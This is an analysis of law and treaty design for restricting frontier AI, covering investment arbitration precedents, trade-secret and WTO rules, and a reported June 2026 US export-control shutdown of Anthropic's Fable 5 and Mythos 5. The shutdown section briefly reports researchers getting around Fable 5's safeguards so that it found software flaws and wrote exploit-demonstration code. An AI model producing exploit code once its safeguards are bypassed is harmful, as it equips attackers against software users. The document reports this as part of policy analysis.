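In 2008 and 2009, Uruguay made tobacco companies cover 80 per cent of the front and back of each packet with health warnings, up from 50 per cent. It also allowed only one version of each brand, so that smokers wouldn't think Marlboro Gold was safer than Marlboro Red. Philip Morris stopped selling seven products there. It brought a claim through its Swiss companies under the investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, and asked for about $22 million.

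The arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay in 2016, with one of the three dissenting in part. They found that Uruguay hadn't expropriated the business, because it had kept enough of its value. They also found that Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health, without discriminating against foreigners or going further than the problem justified. Philip Morris couldn't have expected the rules to stay the same, because Uruguay had never promised this.

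Uruguay could rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and the evidence behind it, without doing its own studies to prove that the measures would work. An AI treaty could help its members in the same way, although there is much less evidence about AI disasters than about smoking.

Uruguay spent about $10 million to win the case, and the arbitrators ordered Philip Morris to repay $7 million of that. A small country could reasonably hesitate to regulate a company with far more money for lawyers.

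Philip Morris tried the same approach against Australia's plain packaging law, after moving ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong, which had a suitable investment treaty with Australia. Arbitrators threw out the claim in 2015 as an abuse of the system. An AI firm that reorganised itself just before a foreseeable dispute would risk the same result.

### Vattenfall and Germany's nuclear exit

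Germany's case turned out differently. In late 2010 it extended the lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 it reversed that decision, and by August it had closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the rest. The Swedish state company Vattenfall ran two of the eight, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, but faults had kept both idle most of the time since 2007.

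Vattenfall sued in the German courts and also sought about €4.7 billion, before interest, from Germany through arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments.

In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the nuclear phase-out. It ruled that parliament could end nuclear power and didn't have to pay for the extra operating years it had granted in 2010 and then withdrew. But a 2002 law had given each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to generate before closing, and the new closing dates left Vattenfall and RWE unable to use all of theirs, while their competitors could. The court required Germany to remedy this, and to compensate companies for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension before the government changed course.

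Germany settled the dispute in 2021 by paying four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.425 billion to Vattenfall. Vattenfall's share covered about 43 million megawatt-hours of lost generation at an agreed price of €33.22 per megawatt-hour. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, so the arbitrators never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

Germany's aim was as genuine as Uruguay's, but Germany paid because it had made specific promises, broken them within months, and treated some companies worse than others. The United States would risk similar claims if it licensed a particular Larkfield training run and cancelled the licence three months later without a safety reason. Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing, is a much weaker basis for a claim because it is a general policy and contains no promise to any firm.

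### Secrets and security in trade law

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Larkfield's weights would qualify. In the United States, federal officials who leak trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison. But employees may reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime, so an AI firm can't use trade-secret law to silence whistleblowers who follow that procedure.

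World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect trade secrets, including certain test data that companies submit to regulators on new medicines and farm chemicals. Governments may publish this data when public safety requires it. No comparable rule covers test results on AI models, so a treaty would have to add one. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of selling the program, but allows regulators to ask for the code during a specific inspection. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

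WTO rules also contain a security exception. A state may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel decided it could check whether such an emergency existed, but it left the state wide discretion over how to respond. The United States maintains that only the state itself can judge this.

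A general worry about future AI might not count as an emergency under the WTO's security exception, so members of an AI treaty that banned chip exports to non-parties could face a complaint. A binding UN Security Council decision would strengthen their position, because the exception also covers duties under the UN Charter. Larkfield couldn't bring a WTO case itself and would need a government to do it.

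### The shutdown of June 2026

The most direct evidence of how a government might restrict a frontier model comes from an American export-control decision, which didn't involve a treaty.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners to use either model, and Anthropic switches both off |
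| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026) confirmed that the Dutch government had no advance notice and that Europeans had no say and no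 right of appeal. Aerdts expected little damage to Dutch business, since the controls had ended and good alternatives were available.

The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Former White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious problem. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

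According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology and a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although its order applied to foreigners from every country.

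The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory plausible, since some answers could be controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign access would be hard to justify unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and that was in dispute. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

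Anthropic had a right of appeal, but not a very useful one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the bureau's head, the Under Secretary. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The Under Secretary must give written reasons but has no fixed deadline, and the decision is final. The Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler defended the letter before Congress in July and said that it had needed no review by other departments.

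Going to court would also have been difficult. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

Negotiation ended the shutdown before the firm's legal rights mattered. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work.

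An 18-day loss of all its cash flow would cost Larkfield about $1 billion, or 0.1 per cent of its value, which would almost certainly not be a taking. The Center for Data Innovation is more worried about the lasting uncertainty, because the government never published a standard for what triggered the controls or what satisfied the government. Smaller firms can also suffer more than the developer. Legion, for example, told the court that losing access threatened its existence.

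Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows what fuller court review can do. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She also found a violation of the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. But the ruling took six months, which is half the sales life of a model sold for a year. Appeals judges were divided when they later sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

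### What to write into the treaty

A transition period is usually the cheapest protection against claims. Suppose Larkfield's 40,000 training chips, which cost $1.25 billion, lose half their remaining value each year. With two years' notice of a cap, Larkfield would have used up about $940 million of the chips' value before the cap applied. But firms could use those two years to train the models the treaty was meant to prevent. A treaty could instead freeze training at the largest scale reached before negotiations began, then lower the limit on fixed dates. The Montreal Protocol similarly based its limits on production in 1986, the year before governments signed it.

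An emergency order can't wait for a transition period, so the government should have to give reasons quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a 72-hour review of the evidence, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed the deadline. Rasser would also match the remedy to the danger. A narrow weakness might need only repair and monitoring, while a more serious one could justify limiting who may use the model. Under such a system, the government might have let Fable 5 stay available in June while Anthropic improved its filter.

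A firm's appeal should go to someone outside the department that issued the order. The July FRONTIER text, for example, lets firms challenge a final suspension in court. Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse this, because export rules already let judges read classified evidence in private. A treaty could also require governments to warn each other before cutting off a model that other members use.

The hardest choice is how much to compensate firms. Paying Larkfield for its full loss under the cap would cost $333 billion, and its rivals would want full compensation too, so governments would probably abandon the treaty. Paying Larkfield only for wasted work would cost about $85 million if the government stopped its 88-day run halfway and each chip cost $2 an hour to run.

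Generous compensation can also encourage bad investments, as the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984. Suppose Larkfield is considering a $10 billion data centre that has a 50 per cent chance of being banned. It would bring in $15 billion without a ban and nothing with one. The expected income is $7.5 billion, less than the cost, so Larkfield shouldn't build it. If the government promised to refund the cost after a ban, the expected income would rise to $12.5 billion. Larkfield would then build, and taxpayers would carry the risk. But a government that never has to compensate firms may impose limits too casually, and firms that expect no compensation will fight the treaty harder.

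A sensible compromise would be for governments to pay firms for licensed work that they stop through no fault of the firm, but not for expected profits or for investments made after the treaty was announced. Governments could offer a liability cap instead of money, as they did for nuclear operators, but this would give firms less reason to be careful.

The treaty should also deal with foreign investors, who might otherwise win from arbitrators what national law refused them. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets its members block investors' claims against tobacco controls. Members of an AI treaty could agree on a similar clause for safety limits, but it wouldn't bind other countries, whose investors could still sue under older treaties. The fairest clause would block only claims against limits that treat domestic and foreign firms alike, so that a government couldn't use safety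 as an excuse to shut out a foreign competitor.
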